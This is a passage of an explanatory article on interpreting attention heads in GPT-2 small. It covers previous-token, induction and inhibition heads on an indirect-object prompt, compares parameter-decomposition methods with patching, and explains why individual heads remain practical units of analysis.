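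Previous-token head 4.11 attends from "went" to the first "John". The strongest contributions to the attention score come from pieces active on almost every token of the prompt, as expected of a head that attends one step back regardless of the words. But pairs that join "follows a name" in the query with "name" in the key also contribute strongly. Deleting these pairs changed the attention from "went" to "John" more than deleting the general ones did. So on this prompt, the previous-token head also responds to content.

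The head writes a "follows a name" signal at "went". In induction head 5.5, a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens after a name direct attention from the second "John" back to "went". When Cao and colleagues deleted this pair from the weights and recalculated head 5.5's attention, the induction pattern disappeared.

This explains only part of induction. The word "and" also follows a name ("Mary"), so a rule that joins "name" with "token after a name" doesn't explain why the head attends to "went" rather than "and". That distinction requires something like "token after John", and the decomposition found no such piece. *Talking Heads* had a similar difficulty with the same two heads.

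Cao and colleagues report that the signal from head 4.11 contributes strongly to a piece of head 5.5's value matrix. This is V-composition. The key piece with the same number is active on the same tokens because the method gives the query, key and value matrices a common set of features. But the key piece may read a different direction, so the strong link to the values doesn't establish one to the keys. The direct evidence for K-composition between these heads still comes from Wang and colleagues' path patching.

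In inhibition head 8.6, the final "to" attends to the second "John". Deleting a query piece for prepositions and a key piece that responds more strongly to a name's second appearance largely suppressed this attention. As with the induction head, the edit shows what determines the attention on one prompt. It doesn't measure how much the model's answer depends on that attention.

### Why researchers still work with heads

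The architecture gives heads a special status. Each head has its own softmax, so the attention a key receives depends on the other keys' scores in that head, not on scores across the whole layer. If a pair of subcomponents spans six heads, it contributes to six separate softmaxes, and whether it changes the attention in each depends on the other scores there. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues standardise interaction strengths within each head. The heads' outputs add up exactly, as do the terms of an attention score once the layer normalisation is fixed.

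Heads also don't have to be searched for. Anyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same head 5.5 and can patch its query, key or value separately in a few runs. The pieces of a parameter decomposition depend on how one trains it. Cao and colleagues compared their method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues by asking a language model to pick the one text that didn't belong with a piece's other examples. On a matrix from Gemma-2 2B, the pieces from their own method scored 0.62 and those from the other method scored 0.20, which is chance. This shows that two decompositions of the same weights can differ a great deal. It doesn't settle which method is better for attention, because Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and included no query or key matrices.

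The objections to using heads as units are strongest against general claims. The line-width head has other jobs, previous-token attention can be spread across much of a layer, and even on the indirect-object task, name mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on whom the sentence names first. None of this refutes the narrower claim that, on a stated set of prompts, a particular head at a particular token attends differently when we change an earlier head's output. A head is still a practical unit for such a claim, but if it has several jobs, the head together with one subspace of its queries or keys is a better unit.

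Patching can help decide when a group of heads would be an even better unit. A researcher could replace the writer's signal in one reader's queries at a time, then in the queries of all the candidate readers at once. If each single patch shifts that reader's attention but hardly changes the model's answer, while the joint patch clearly changes the answer, then the answer depends on the group.
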